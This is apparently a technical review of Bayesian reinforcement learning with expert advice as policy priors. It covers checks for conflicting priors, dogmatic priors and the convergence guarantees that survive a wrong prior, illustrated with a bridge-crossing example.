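| Gridworld | 26 | −1.3 | 0.53 | 1.8 | 2.3 | −2.1 |
| Hallway | 57 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Beach | 100 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Rock sampling | 257 | −1.6 | −0.53 | −1.3 | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| Tag | 870 | −9.4 | −2.8 | −4.1 | −1.7 | −9.1 |
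| Image search | 16,321 | −5.0 | −3.6 | −4.2 | 13 | −5.0 |

The alternating method performed best on nine of the ten problems. The second method beat reweighting on the seven smallest problems but did worse on the three largest, which is consistent with the concern that separately sampled worlds and policies rarely suit each other in large problems.

These trials were only a third as long as Doshi-Velez's earlier tests of the baseline, and she notes that the baseline often failed to learn the task in this time. The results are good evidence that demonstrations save time, but not that they improve the agent's performance in the long run.

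Both the paper and the thesis claim that expert data "never reduces performance", but the table contradicts this. On the beach problem, where the agent had to track a ball on a grid, two of the three methods that used the expert's choices scored below the baseline, and EM, which ignored those choices, scored highest. EM used a model of at most 25 states in a world of 100, although the paper describes its models as having the correct size. Reweighting also scored slightly below the baseline on the network problem. These losses may be due to chance, since there were only ten trials and the table gives no margins of error, but the same uncertainty means the results can't show that expert data never reduces performance.

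The scores also don't separate caution from incompetence. In her longer tests on the tiger problem, Doshi-Velez found that EM quickly settled on never opening a door, which avoids the tiger but earned the lowest reward of all.

### What the expert left undone

An expert's demonstrations also show what the expert avoided. If a guide who knows the bridge never crosses it, an agent that assumes the guide plans well must find a reason. Because the possible worlds in this method include rewards, the agent can conclude either that the bridge often fails or that crossing it earns little reward. In both cases, the agent has formed a belief about the world, which later experience can refute. In another tiger experiment, the agent learned never to open a third door, but it soon adapted when the reward could appear behind that door too. This is good learning, but it would be a failure if someone had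 meant the door to stay shut.

Hospital records show how hard omissions are to interpret. Benac and colleagues, whose hard constraints treat untried actions as inferior, used records of 1,684 intensive care admissions. Clinicians never gave intravenous fluids to one group of patients, who had low blood pressure, poor oxygenation and very high creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys). Simple counting therefore made every outcome of giving fluids equally likely. In the constrained model's most likely outcomes, blood pressure and creatinine improved or stayed the same, though the model spread its probability almost evenly.

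Benac and colleagues consider this more informative than simple counting, and more realistic than another method that put all the probability on one outcome. But no patient in the group had received the treatment, so the records can't confirm the prediction. The clinicians may have feared a harm that the reward function doesn't measure, in which case the model represents their decision as a mild disadvantage of fluids and omits their actual reason.

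The Bayesian method chose an acceptable action in 100% of the patient states, compared with 51% for a belief that did not use the clinicians' expertise. Nobody knows the true model of the patients, so "acceptable" presumably means an action that clinicians took. If so, the constraints almost guarantee the 100% result.

Changing the goal is a more revealing test, because accurate knowledge of the world should remain useful when the rewards change. In randomly generated worlds, the Bayesian method chose acceptable actions in 75% of states under the original rewards. When Benac and colleagues reversed which states were desirable, this fell to 38%, below the 46% for simple counting. The version of their method that produces a single estimate did better, at 50%. The expert had little reason to try the actions that the new goal required, so the demonstrations contained little information about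 them.

Other researchers treat the expert's choices as soft evidence and estimate how much to trust them. *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) multiplies the model prior by the probability of the demonstrated transitions and by the probability that an expert of a given competence would have chosen those actions. The agent then continues with posterior sampling. This resembles reweighting, but an occasional mistake by the expert no longer eliminates the true world.

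Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Posterior Sampling*, study how an agent can learn from an expert whose competence is unknown. They prove a bound on the exact algorithm's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with an optimal agent. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the bound on average loss per step shrinks. In their experiments on tasks that are hard to explore, an approximate version needed only a small set of demonstrations to beat learners that had none.

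Under the soft-max rule with c = 1, an expert is only moderately reliable. Each trip on which the guide walks multiplies the odds of θ = 0.2 by e^0.6, or about 1.8. After ten such trips, an agent that started at 50% is 99.8% sure that the bridge is bad. Five safe crossings by strangers would still change its mind. Even without those crossings, posterior sampling would occasionally send the agent across the bridge, although the guide never crossed it. Copying the guide's actions would avoid this, but it requires treating the guide's policy as something to follow.

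An expert can also be skilled but misinformed. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (2023) models skill and knowledge separately by giving its simulated expert a noisy view of the true model and a competence parameter for how well the expert acts on that view. One of its two ways to estimate competence uses entropy, a measure of how varied the actions are. If less variety counts as greater competence, a guide who always avoids the bridge because of a fear of heights will look highly competent, and the agent will become even more confident that the bridge is bad.

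## Checking whether the two priors agree

Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the bridge is sound (θ = 0.8), and a villager is 95% sure that walking round it is optimal. Multiplying or averaging the two priors gives a 50% probability that the bridge is sound, which is what the agent would have believed if nobody had told it anything. A designer can't tell from the 50% that two confident people disagree, so they have to look for the disagreement before combining the priors.

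Two priors can conflict because no model is possible under both, or because each gives high probability to models that are unlikely under the other. They can also agree while the reward function omits something the designer cares about. This case is the hardest to catch because any check that relies on the reward function will miss the omission.

### When no model fits both priors

Doshi-Velez and colleagues have the designer specify the two priors separately, and therefore require some models to have non-zero probability under both priors "in the limit of data". Their strict formula multiplies the two priors, so if the engineer is certain that θ is 0.8 and the villager is certain that walking round is optimal, the product is zero for both models. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, and the posterior is undefined whatever the data.

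A programmer could avoid the crash by replacing the zeros with tiny numbers, but the choice of numbers would then determine the agent's conclusion. If the engineer's zero becomes one in a million and the villager's becomes one in a thousand, the agent assigns a 99.9% probability to the bridge being sound. Swapping the two numbers gives the same probability to the bridge being bad.

Dirichlet distributions with positive counts don't cause this problem, but hard limits can. For example, an engineer's truncated prior might allow only values of θ above 0.7, while a rule that crossing is never optimal allows only values up to 0.5.

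The agent can learn the true model only if both priors give that model some weight. Overlap on other models isn't enough. Suppose the model prior is 50:50 and the villager is certain that θ = 0.2. The posterior then exists, but it gives θ = 0.2 a probability of 100%, even after a thousand safe crossings. The designer can't verify in advance that both priors include the true model, but can list what each prior excludes and ask whether anyone really thinks it impossible.

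The formula can also discard advice without producing an error. In the earlier permission example, the designer gives 90% to asking the warden first, and 5% each to walking round and crossing without asking. Since asking first isn't the best policy in any model, the formula never uses the 90%. It multiplies both halves of a 50:50 model prior by 5% and returns 50:50. The designer can catch this by adding up the policy prior over every policy that is optimal in at least one possible model. Here the total is 10%, so most of the advice can't be a belief about the environment under this reward function.

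### When the priors favour different models

Suppose the model prior is 50:50, which implies a 50% chance that walking round is optimal. If the policy prior puts that chance at 95%, the designer has assigned two different probabilities to the same claim.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they join two models that share a quantity but have different priors for it. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (Goudie, Presanis and colleagues, 2016) includes cases where that quantity is a deterministic function of other unknowns, just as the optimal policy is a deterministic function of the transition model. The table applies three of the pooling rules from the paper to the bridge, using equal weights where a rule averages the priors.

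| Rule | Initial probability of θ = 0.2 | Safe crossings before crossing looks better | Probability of θ = 0.8 by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the priors | 0.95 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Average their logarithms | 0.81 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Average their probabilities | 0.725 | 1 | 0.60 |

Averaging the probabilities also compromises equally between the two constraints, missing each target by 0.225. It makes the villager's advice much easier to overturn than multiplying the priors does. If the agent multiplies them, it starts at 0.95, which leaves a probability of 0.05 for θ = 0.8. Each safe crossing multiplies the odds of θ = 0.8 by four. Three safe crossings raise its probability to 0.77 and the expected reward of crossing from 0.46 to 1.33, so the agent starts to cross.

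The agent might learn this from watching other people. If nobody crosses, its belief never changes. An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best will then walk round forever, whether or not the villager was right, and it will never see data that reveals the conflict.

Multiplying the two priors is suitable when their sources are independent. Suppose θ could be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.8, each with probability 25%. The model prior gives walking round a 75% chance of being optimal, and multiplying by the villager's prior raises this to 98%. But if the villager's 95% already took the engineer's knowledge into account, the answer should stay at 95%, because multiplying counts the same knowledge twice.

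Multiplication can also concentrate probability on values that both sources considered unlikely. Suppose the engineer's belief about the chance of failure is Beta(1,9), and the villager's advice implies Beta(9,1). Each assigns only about a 1% probability to a failure rate between 0.4 and 0.6. Their normalized product is Beta(9,9), which assigns that range a 60% probability. Goudie and colleagues call multiplication "arguably the least intuitive" of these rules because its results are so concentrated. They advise investigating any substantial conflict between priors before combining them.

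### Pavlov's consistency measure

Despite its name, Pavlov's consistency measure, ζ, is higher when the priors are less consistent. His thesis prints it as

ζ = maxₖ | P₀(θᵏ) − pₖ Σₖ′ pₖ′ |

P₀(θᵏ) is the model prior's density at the k-th sampled model, and pₖ is the probability that the policy prior implies for that model. The pₖ add up to 1, so the sum has no effect and the formula subtracts a probability from a density, which is on a different scale. In Pavlov's two-state test world, the model prior's density peaks at about 30, while pₖ can't exceed 1.

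The formula makes sense if the sum runs over the densities instead:

ζ = maxₖ | P₀(θᵏ) − pₖ Σₖ′ P₀(θᵏ′) |

This puts pₖ on the same scale as the density before the two are compared. The thesis seems to contain the same mistake in an earlier constraint, where a similar sum should convert densities into probabilities.

Pavlov tested ζ on the three pairs of priors he had defined for that world, using 10 sampled models and 10 sampled policies and averaging over 100 repetitions. The consistent priors scored 3.66, the less consistent ones 4.04 and the inconsistent ones 5.25. The size of these differences is further evidence for the corrected formula. With a fixed set of models, changing the policy prior could change the printed version of ζ by at most 1, but the highest and lowest scores differ by 1.59. The printed version could produce this gap only if Pavlov drew new models for each pair and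 chance widened the difference.

The ranking is correct, but it gives no threshold for deciding when priors are consistent enough. Even the consistent pair scored 3.66, and the scale depends on how sharply the model prior is peaked. If the world had one more unknown probability with exponents of 14 and 6, the peak density would be four times as high. Drawing more models also makes it more likely that one lands near the peak. Pavlov doesn't report how much the scores varied between repetitions, so the 10% gap between the two lowest scores could be due to chance.

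On the bridge, θ has only two possible values, so both priors give ordinary probabilities and ζ stays between 0 and 1. With a 50:50 model prior and a 95% policy prior, ζ is 0.45. This is high even though nobody has contradicted the villager, because the 50:50 prior represents ignorance. If the engineer were 95% sure that the bridge is sound, ζ would be 0.90. The designer needs to know whether ignorance or disagreement produced the number. Poupart and Pavlov left ζ out of their paper.

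### Comparing the priors state by state

A more useful check is to draw models from the model prior, solve each one, and count how often each action is optimal in each state. The designer can then compare these frequencies with the policy prior. This is a form of prior predictive check, which compares what a prior implies with something known or observed.

The frequencies can be calculated exactly for Pavlov's test world. In either state, the best action is the one more likely to put the agent in s2 next. The table gives the probability that a1 is the best action, with Pavlov's policy parameter interpreted as the probability that an action is optimal.

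| Source | a1 best in s1 | a1 best in s2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model prior | 25% | 82% |
| Consistent policy prior | 4% | 96% |
| Less consistent policy prior | 91% | 85% |
| Inconsistent policy prior | 96% | 4% |

The less consistent policy prior agrees with the model prior about s2 and contradicts it about s1. A designer who saw only its score of 4.04 wouldn't know which piece of advice to question. In larger problems, this check requires solving every sampled model. But it doesn't require sampling policies, so it doesn't matter that random policies are rarely close to optimal.

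### Checking the priors against data

Once some data exist, they can show which source is wrong. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) define prior-data conflict as a prior putting most of its weight on parameter values that would make the data surprising. They first check whether any parameter value fits the data. For example, if the bridge weakens with every crossing, there may be no constant θ that fits, and then checking the prior over θ is pointless.

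One way to check for a conflict is to use the prior to calculate the probability of each possible result, then add up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the one observed. A small total indicates a conflict. Under a Beta(5,20) prior, which has a mean success rate of 20%, nine successes in ten attempts give a total of about 0.0001, while two successes give 0.74. Under a uniform prior, every number of successes is equally likely, so the total is always 1 and the check never finds a conflict.

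The check uses only the number of successes, because their order adds no information about θ. Box proposed a similar calculation in 1980 using the full data. *A limit result for the prior predictive* objects that Box's calculation is not an appropriate check of the prior, and recommends separating faults in the prior from faults in the model.

In the bridge example, this check can miss a change that a cautious designer would want to know about. Suppose the agent starts 95% sure that θ is 0.2 and sees eight of ten strangers cross safely. The check's total is 0.054, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the agent's belief in θ = 0.8 has risen from 5% to 99.5%. The result isn't very surprising because the prior allowed a 5% chance of a sound bridge. If the designer meant the 95% as a precaution, the agent has lost it and the check hasn't flagged the loss.

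A more targeted check would test whether the data count against the advice itself. *Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2021) places the original prior in a larger family of priors and tests whether the data favour moving away from it. The choice of family can help show the kind of conflict. In the bridge example, the designer could raise the villager's probabilities to a power w, so that w = 1 keeps the advice and w = 0 ignores it. The strangers' results are about ten times as likely with w = 0 as with w = 1, which is evidence against the villager's advice as a claim about the bridge.

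Evans and Moshonov say that changing a prior just to remove a conflict is hard to justify scientifically. They suggest collecting more data, because with enough data the prior hardly matters. For the Beta(5,20) prior, their formula requires 437 observations to guarantee that the most probable success rate is within 0.05 of the one a uniform prior would give. This is reasonable advice for a statistician, but an agent might have to collect those observations by crossing the bridge 437 times itself, after someone told it to avoid that bridge.

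### When the priors agree but the reward is incomplete

Now suppose the engineer and the villager agree. The engineer is 95% sure that θ is 0.2, the villager is 95% sure that walking round is optimal, and ζ is zero. But the villager objects to crossing because people who cross knock stones onto the boats below, and the reward function leaves out the boats. If somebody raises the payoff for a successful crossing from 2 to 6, the expected reward for crossing becomes 1.38 and the agent crosses. The earlier checks couldn't have revealed this problem, because they used the same incomplete reward function to determine the optimal policy.

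A harm missing from the reward can also make two correct experts appear to disagree. Suppose the engineer is right that the bridge is sound, and the villager is right that, because of the boats, nobody should cross it. The policy prior then turns the villager's warning into a false claim about the bridge, as in Pavlov's second method.

After a few safe crossings, the agent will correctly conclude that the bridge is sound, but it will have seen nothing that addresses the villager's objection. A policy prior of 99.9% would only take longer to overturn, and the agent would be more wrong about the bridge in the meantime. A designer who wants the precaution to last has to find out why the villager gave the advice.

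### Repairing a conflict

Pavlov and Poupart promised in their early abstract to explain how to resolve inconsistencies. In the thesis, Pavlov mostly absorbs them into an error term and leaves their removal to future work. Pavlov suggests using ζ to identify the constraints that cause an inconsistency and rejecting them automatically, on the grounds that they are probably wrong. This is a bad idea for safety advice, because a precaution against a harm missing from the reward function will often conflict with everything else the agent has been told, and so would be among the first to be rejected.

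He also mentions asking the experts again, which is much better. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* similarly argues that an analyst who finds a conflict should re-examine the model and the data sources.

To prepare for that conversation, the designer can simulate the agent with the combined prior. In each run, the designer draws a model, lets the agent act in it and updates the agent's belief as results come in. Some runs should include evidence that overturns the advice, such as strangers crossing safely, because a run in which the agent always walks round won't reveal the problem. Others should start in rare situations where the advice matters, since random runs may never reach them.

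The state-by-state comparison then shows which statements conflict, and the designer can show the relevant simulations to the people who made those statements. In the bridge example, the villager would see the agent walk round at first, watch three strangers cross safely, and then cross. The designer can then ask whether the villager would still object if the bridge were certainly sound. If not, the advice was based on a belief about the bridge, which evidence should be able to overturn. If the villager would still object, they have a reason that the reward function doesn't include.

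The experts should also see some simulations where the priors agree, because people can recognize a harm that the reward function omits. Changing the payoffs also helps reveal such harms. For example, a villager who watches the agent cross for a payoff of 6 may mention the boats for the first time.

The designer can then correct the reward. If θ is 0.8, crossing is worth 0.6 more than walking round, so a penalty of more than 0.6 per crossing for the danger to the boats makes walking round optimal in both models. The villager's advice then fits both models equally well, and multiplying the priors leaves the belief about the bridge at 50:50. Suppose the penalty is 1. After three safe crossings by strangers, the agent is 98% sure that the bridge is sound, but it still walks round because crossing is worth at most 0.6 more than walking round, before the penalty.

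But the charge has to reflect the actual harm. If the designer sets it just high enough to keep the agent off the bridge at current payoffs, a higher payoff will outweigh it. With a payoff of 6 and a charge of 1, crossing a sound bridge is worth 3.8. If the villager says no payoff would justify crossing, no finite charge can represent that advice, and the designer has to restrict the agent's actions directly.

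## Judging which guarantees survive a wrong or conflicting prior

A prior may still be wrong after the designer has compared the priors and questioned the experts. Poupart and Pavlov claim that wrong prior knowledge only makes the agent slower. Each observation updates the belief, they argue, so the agent should still find the true model and act optimally from then on. They also claim that their second method inherits the convergence guarantees of the algorithm it feeds.

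This argument holds only if the belief gives the true model some weight, the agent keeps taking actions whose results distinguish that model from the alternatives, and the algorithm's guarantee applies in the true environment rather than on average over environments drawn from the prior. A Dirichlet mixture with positive counts meets the first condition, but the other two depend on the algorithm. BEETLE, which Poupart and Pavlov used, approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, so it can guarantee at most good expected performance under the agent's own belief.

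### The price of a low prior weight

Suppose the bridge is sound (θ = 0.8), but the agent starts with odds of a million to one against this. Each safe crossing multiplies the odds of θ = 0.8 by four, and each failure divides them by four. Ten more safe crossings than failures multiply the odds by about 1.05 million. The odds are then about even, and crossing is as good as walking round.

| Initial odds against θ = 0.8 | Net safe crossings to reach even odds | Average number of crossings this takes |
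|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | 3 | 5 |
| a thousand to 1 | 5 | 8 |
| a million to 1 | 10 | 17 |
| a billion to 1 | 15 | 25 |
| zero weight on θ = 0.8 | never | never |

Making the prior a thousand times stronger adds only five net crossings. A designer therefore can't get lasting caution by choosing a more extreme probability, unless that probability is zero.

If the agent watches strangers make these crossings, Poupart and Pavlov are right that a wrong prior only slows it down. If the agent has to make the crossings itself, their claim depends on whether it does.

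### Why a Bayes-optimal agent may stop learning

A belief has posterior consistency if it concentrates on the true model as data accumulate. Bayes' rule can't make it do so with uninformative data, such as the results of walking round the bridge, and a Bayes-optimal agent may correctly decide that further information isn't worth the reward it would give up to get it.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent crosses only if it gives θ = 0.8 a probability above about 16%. With a discount factor of 0.99, it cares more about future trips and crosses if the probability is above about 2%. An agent with the lower discount factor that starts at 50% stops crossing after two net failures, which bring its belief down to 6%. On a sound bridge, this happens to one agent in 16. Those agents walk round forever and lose 0.6 on every trip, and their belief stays at 6%.

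The villager's advice makes this more likely, because it lowers the agent's initial belief that the bridge is sound from 50% to 5%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent then never crosses. With 0.99, it tries the bridge but has a 25% chance of giving up permanently even though the bridge is sound. So the effect of the wrong advice can be permanent or wear off, depending on the discount factor, which the designer probably chose for other reasons.

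*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a guarantee that survives a wrong prior, called on-policy convergence. As long as the true environment has some weight in the prior, the agent learns to predict the value of the policy it is following, but it may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take. An agent that always walks round predicts a reward of 1 per trip and always gets it, so a designer who judged the agent by the accuracy of its predictions would find nothing wrong.

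### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter show how to build a prior that makes a Bayes-optimal agent follow almost any policy. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter that assigns some prior probability to every computable environment and acts optimally under that prior. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful for testing what Bayesian reasoning can guarantee by itself.

Their construction uses rewards between 0 and 1, so let walking round pay 0.5 and a successful crossing pay 1. Values are also on a scale from 0 to 1, so walking round forever is worth 0.5. The construction then goes as follows:

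1. Start with an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, ξ. Choose a policy, here "always walk round", and a small number ε, here 0.1.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. Once the agent departs from it, ν pays 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
3. Form the new prior ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. After rescaling, ν has a weight of 1/(1 + ε), or 91%, and ξ has the remaining 9%.
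4. Let the agent follow the policy. Both parts of the prior give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 91% and 9%.
5. Compare the actions. Crossing is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most 0.09 overall. Walking round is worth 0.5, so the agent walks.

The same argument works for any computable policy. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects the policy's value to be more than ε, because departing from the policy has a value of at most ε/(1 + ε).

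This prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, including the true one, and still fails, so having the truth in the support isn't enough. Watching strangers cross safely doesn't help either. Three safe crossings were enough to overturn the villager's advice, but ν penalizes only the agent's own departures and is the same as ξ for strangers, so the agent could watch a million people cross safely and still expect to lose everything if it followed them.

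This construction could make a policy prior binding, but it works reliably only for an agent that plans perfectly and never slips. Even for such an agent, the prior would no longer guarantee that it stays off the bridge if a flood cut the value of walking round to less than ε, and a flood is when the designer may need the rule most. An agent that slips onto the bridge and then receives any reward has disproved ν, and all its belief moves back to ξ. An agent that uses posterior sampling would draw something other than ν about 9% of the time, and could cross whenever the environment it drew favoured crossing.

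It can also lock in bad behaviour. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only a third of the bits right earns enough reward for the agent to keep following it, although random guessing would do better.

Leike and Hutter say that these results apply to Bayesian reinforcement learning agents generally if the designer can reweight the prior at will. They name one exception, which requires ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and an agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes. Hell can't exist in these environments because nothing the agent does is irreversible. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, an earlier paper by Hutter, proves more generally that if one policy can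 approach the optimal average reward in every environment in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture of those environments does so too.

Neither result is enough to support Poupart and Pavlov's claim, because an agent with a fixed discount factor doesn't look further ahead over time, and a robot that falls in the river may not recover.

Extra exploration can restore convergence. Leike's 2015 slides describe Lattimore's BayesExp algorithm. When the agent expects to learn more than a threshold amount, it follows an information-seeking policy for a while. Otherwise, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent eventually investigates ever smaller uncertainties. Its average shortfall from the optimal value then goes to zero in every environment in the class.

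Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it assigns a high probability to their being extremely damaging or dangerous. They add that an agent can satisfy a convergence guarantee by entering a trap, a part of the environment that it can't leave and where good behaviour is easy to learn but yields very little reward. For example, a robot stuck at the bottom of a river may be acting optimally for its situation. Guaranteed convergence is therefore a poor measure of safety.

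### Guarantees that average over the prior

Posterior sampling keeps exploring where a Bayes-optimal agent can stop. As long as θ = 0.8 has some weight, the agent may draw it and cross. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) calls this method Thompson sampling and relies on an earlier proof that it approaches the optimal value even in very general classes of environment where Bayes-optimal agents can fail. The proof requires that the true environment is in the class and that the agent follows each sampled policy for long enough to see its effects.

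That guarantee gives no deadline. The best-known bound on how much reward posterior sampling loses comes from Osband, Russo and Van Roy, who proved it in 2013. If an environment has S states and A actions and the agent works in episodes of length τ, its expected regret after T steps grows at most in proportion to

τ · S · √(A·T)

apart from logarithmic factors.

"Expected" here means averaged over the random results of actions, the agent's random draws, and the environment itself, which the proof assumes is drawn from the agent's prior. Under that assumption, the true model and the sampled model have the same distribution given everything the agent has seen, so their optimal values are equal on average. The proof depends on this step, which fails if the prior is wrong.

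An agent can have low average regret and still perform terribly in the environment it actually faces. Under the million-to-one prior, if θ is 0.8, an agent using posterior sampling waits a million trips on average before its first crossing and loses about 600,000 units of reward while it waits. This loss has a weight of one in a million in the average over the prior, so it adds only about 0.6 to the average regret. In general, if an environment has prior probability w, a bound of R on the average regret implies only a bound of R/w on the regret in that environment.

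Posterior sampling would also eventually send this agent across a bad bridge, so the property that guarantees learning also defeats the precaution.

### When the prior is only slightly wrong

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a bound that doesn't assume a correct prior. In their main setting, each task comes from a true prior P, and the agent chooses an action H times within the task. They compare two agents that use posterior sampling, one with P and one with a wrong prior P′. If the average rewards of any two actions differ by at most B, the expected total rewards of the two agents differ by at most

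2 · H² · TV(P, P′) · B

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors assign to the same event. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions or the form of the priors.

The H² comes from two effects that each contribute a factor of H. At each step, the wrong prior changes the probabilities of the agent's actions by at most 2·TV on average, so the chance that it changes any action over H steps is at most 2·H·TV. If it does, the agent can lose up to B on each of H steps.

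Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the H² factor is unavoidable in general. For some pairs of priors with average rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is close to H²·TV/2, a quarter of the upper bound. Their example needs far more actions than steps, so the bridge, which has only two actions, may be less sensitive to a wrong prior.

On the bridge, B is 0.6. If the two priors differ by 0.01 and the agent makes ten trips, the bound is 1.2, compared with a maximum loss of 6. With 50 trips, the bound is 30, which is also the most the agent could lose by taking the worse action every time. In general, the bound is informative only if the distance between the priors is less than 1/(2H).

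Conflicting priors are much further apart than that. The engineer gives θ = 0.8 a probability of 95% and the villager gives it 5%, so the distance between them is 0.9. At that distance, the bound is uninformative even for a single trip. Simchowitz and colleagues say that performance "degrades gracefully" with misspecification, but this applies to small errors, so it doesn't help a designer whose experts contradict each other.

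If the agent faces only one bridge, the true prior puts all its probability on that bridge's actual θ. The distance between the agent's prior and the true prior is then 1 minus the probability that the agent's prior assigns to that θ. For ten trips, the bound is informative only if that probability is more than 95%.

The result also covers other algorithms whose action probabilities change by at most n times the change in belief. The bound then becomes 2·n·H²·TV·B. An agent that bases each action on n samples from its belief meets this condition. One planner draws k₁ samples for each action and k₂ more to look a step ahead, which gives n = A·k₁·(2k₂ + 3). With two actions and 100 samples at each stage, n is 40,600, and the bound is informative only if the priors are almost identical.

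An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value doesn't meet the condition for any n. On its last trip, it walks around if it is 49.9% sure of the bridge and crosses if it is 50.1% sure. BEETLE also picks the best action under its belief, so Poupart and Pavlov can't use this bound for it.

An agent that faces many similar tasks can learn a better prior from them. In one experiment, Simchowitz and colleagues gave agents a series of tasks with six actions and ten steps each. Two agents that estimated the prior from early tasks quickly overtook one that kept a wrong prior. Learning which actions tended to be good together also helped, but could take many more tasks.

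For Beta priors, halving the error provably takes about four times as many tasks. The procedure sets aside an equal share of the early tasks for testing each action. If the tasks were a series of bridges, the agent would cross half of the early ones, which is hard to justify if the prior was meant to keep it off them.

### Close to Bayes-optimal or close to optimal

A wrong prior affects two common guarantees for reinforcement learning in opposite ways. An algorithm is near-Bayes-optimal if, after a limited number of steps, it does almost as well as the Bayes-optimal policy for its belief. An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct" in a Markov decision process) if, with high probability, it falls noticeably short of the truly optimal policy on only a limited number of steps. Both limits grow at most polynomially in quantities such as the number of states and actions.

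The PAC-MDP guarantee holds in every environment in the class, whatever the agent believed at first. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that an algorithm can be near-Bayes-optimal without being PAC-MDP. Their near-Bayes-optimal algorithm adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions, but the bonus shrinks too quickly for the algorithm to be PAC-MDP.

Never crossing is exactly Bayes-optimal for the agent with a 5% belief that the bridge is sound and a discount factor of 0.9. That agent therefore meets the first guarantee, even though it loses 0.6 per trip if the bridge is sound. A PAC-MDP agent has to test the bridge unless it can learn about it another way. If θ can only be 0.2 or 0.8, an agent that starts at 50:50 needs about five crossings on average to become 98% sure of the value.

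So the near-Bayes-optimal agent keeps following the villager's advice even when it is wrong. The PAC-MDP guarantee requires the agent to try every promising action, which means testing even correct advice, so a designer who wants to prevent even the first crossing can't accept it. Like BayesExp, a PAC-MDP agent can also satisfy its guarantee after sinking to the bottom of the river, because the definition compares it with the best policy from the state it has reached.

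### Agents that predict their own behaviour

A policy prior can also be a forecast of the agent's own behavior. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent with one Bayesian mixture over environments and another over its own possible policies. AIXI finds the best plan by searching through all possible futures. Self-AIXI instead assumes that, after its next action, it will behave as its policy mixture predicts, and chooses the action with the highest expected value on that assumption. After acting, it updates the weight of each policy in the mixture according to how well that policy predicted the action.

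Each choice is at least as good as the average action that the mixture predicts. As the agent gets better at predicting these small improvements, it comes to expect them from itself and can improve on them again. In experiments with simplified versions, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if the true environment is in the class of environments, Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class of policies, and the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this last condition limits how much further from optimal the agent can be after an action it wouldn't normally take. With a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall from optimal after such an action can be at most about 1.11 times the shortfall on its usual path. They conjecture that this condition holds except in some exotic cases.

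The following example shows why the theorem needs some condition of this kind. Suppose walking round pays 1. Crossing a first bridge pays nothing, but crossing a second one straight afterwards pays 5 and brings the agent back to the start. The agent knows that both bridges are sound. Its policy mixture starts with two policies at 50% each:

- The first never crosses the first bridge, but would cross the second if it ever got there.
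- The second crosses the first bridge half the time, and then turns back 99% of the time for no reward.

Only the second policy crosses the first bridge, so when the agent considers crossing, it infers that it must be following that policy and would probably turn back. It therefore walks round, as the first policy would. Its predictions of its own actions become almost perfect, and the first policy is in fact the one it follows. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking round forever is worth 10 and crossing both bridges repeatedly is worth 23.7. The agent misses the better plan because it is wrong about what it would do after crossing the first bridge, even though its model of the environment is perfect.

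Wyeth and colleagues found several gaps in the original proof. Catt and colleagues' published formula for the value of an action doesn't update the policy weights on the action under consideration. With that formula, the agent in the example would cross, because it would still give its actual policy a weight of at least 50%. Wyeth and colleagues think the formula is probably a mistake, since it is inconsistent with the rest of the paper.

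Catt and colleagues also didn't construct a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own policy. This is hard because the policy depends on the mixture, which has to contain that policy. Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that can answer questions about programs that consult the device itself, sometimes answering at random to avoid contradictions. But they don't resolve the third condition, which they call "slightly unnatural", and they say nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policy and environment classes.

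*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies embedded agents, which are part of the world they model, so their beliefs about the world include beliefs about their own actions. It proves that Self-AIXI doesn't always converge to AIXI, and that planning any fixed number of steps ahead before relying on self-prediction doesn't guarantee convergence either.

Random exploration can remove the need for the third condition. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random gets within any chosen distance of the optimal value. The proof still requires the agent's mixtures to include the truth about both the environment and its own behaviour. In the two-bridge example, the agent would learn that it occasionally crosses the first bridge by accident, so crossing would no longer imply that it was about to turn back.

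They prove a similar result for their own agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment and directly predicts how much reward will follow each action. Because AIQI also explores at random, it will eventually cross the bridge, however little reward it predicts for doing so.

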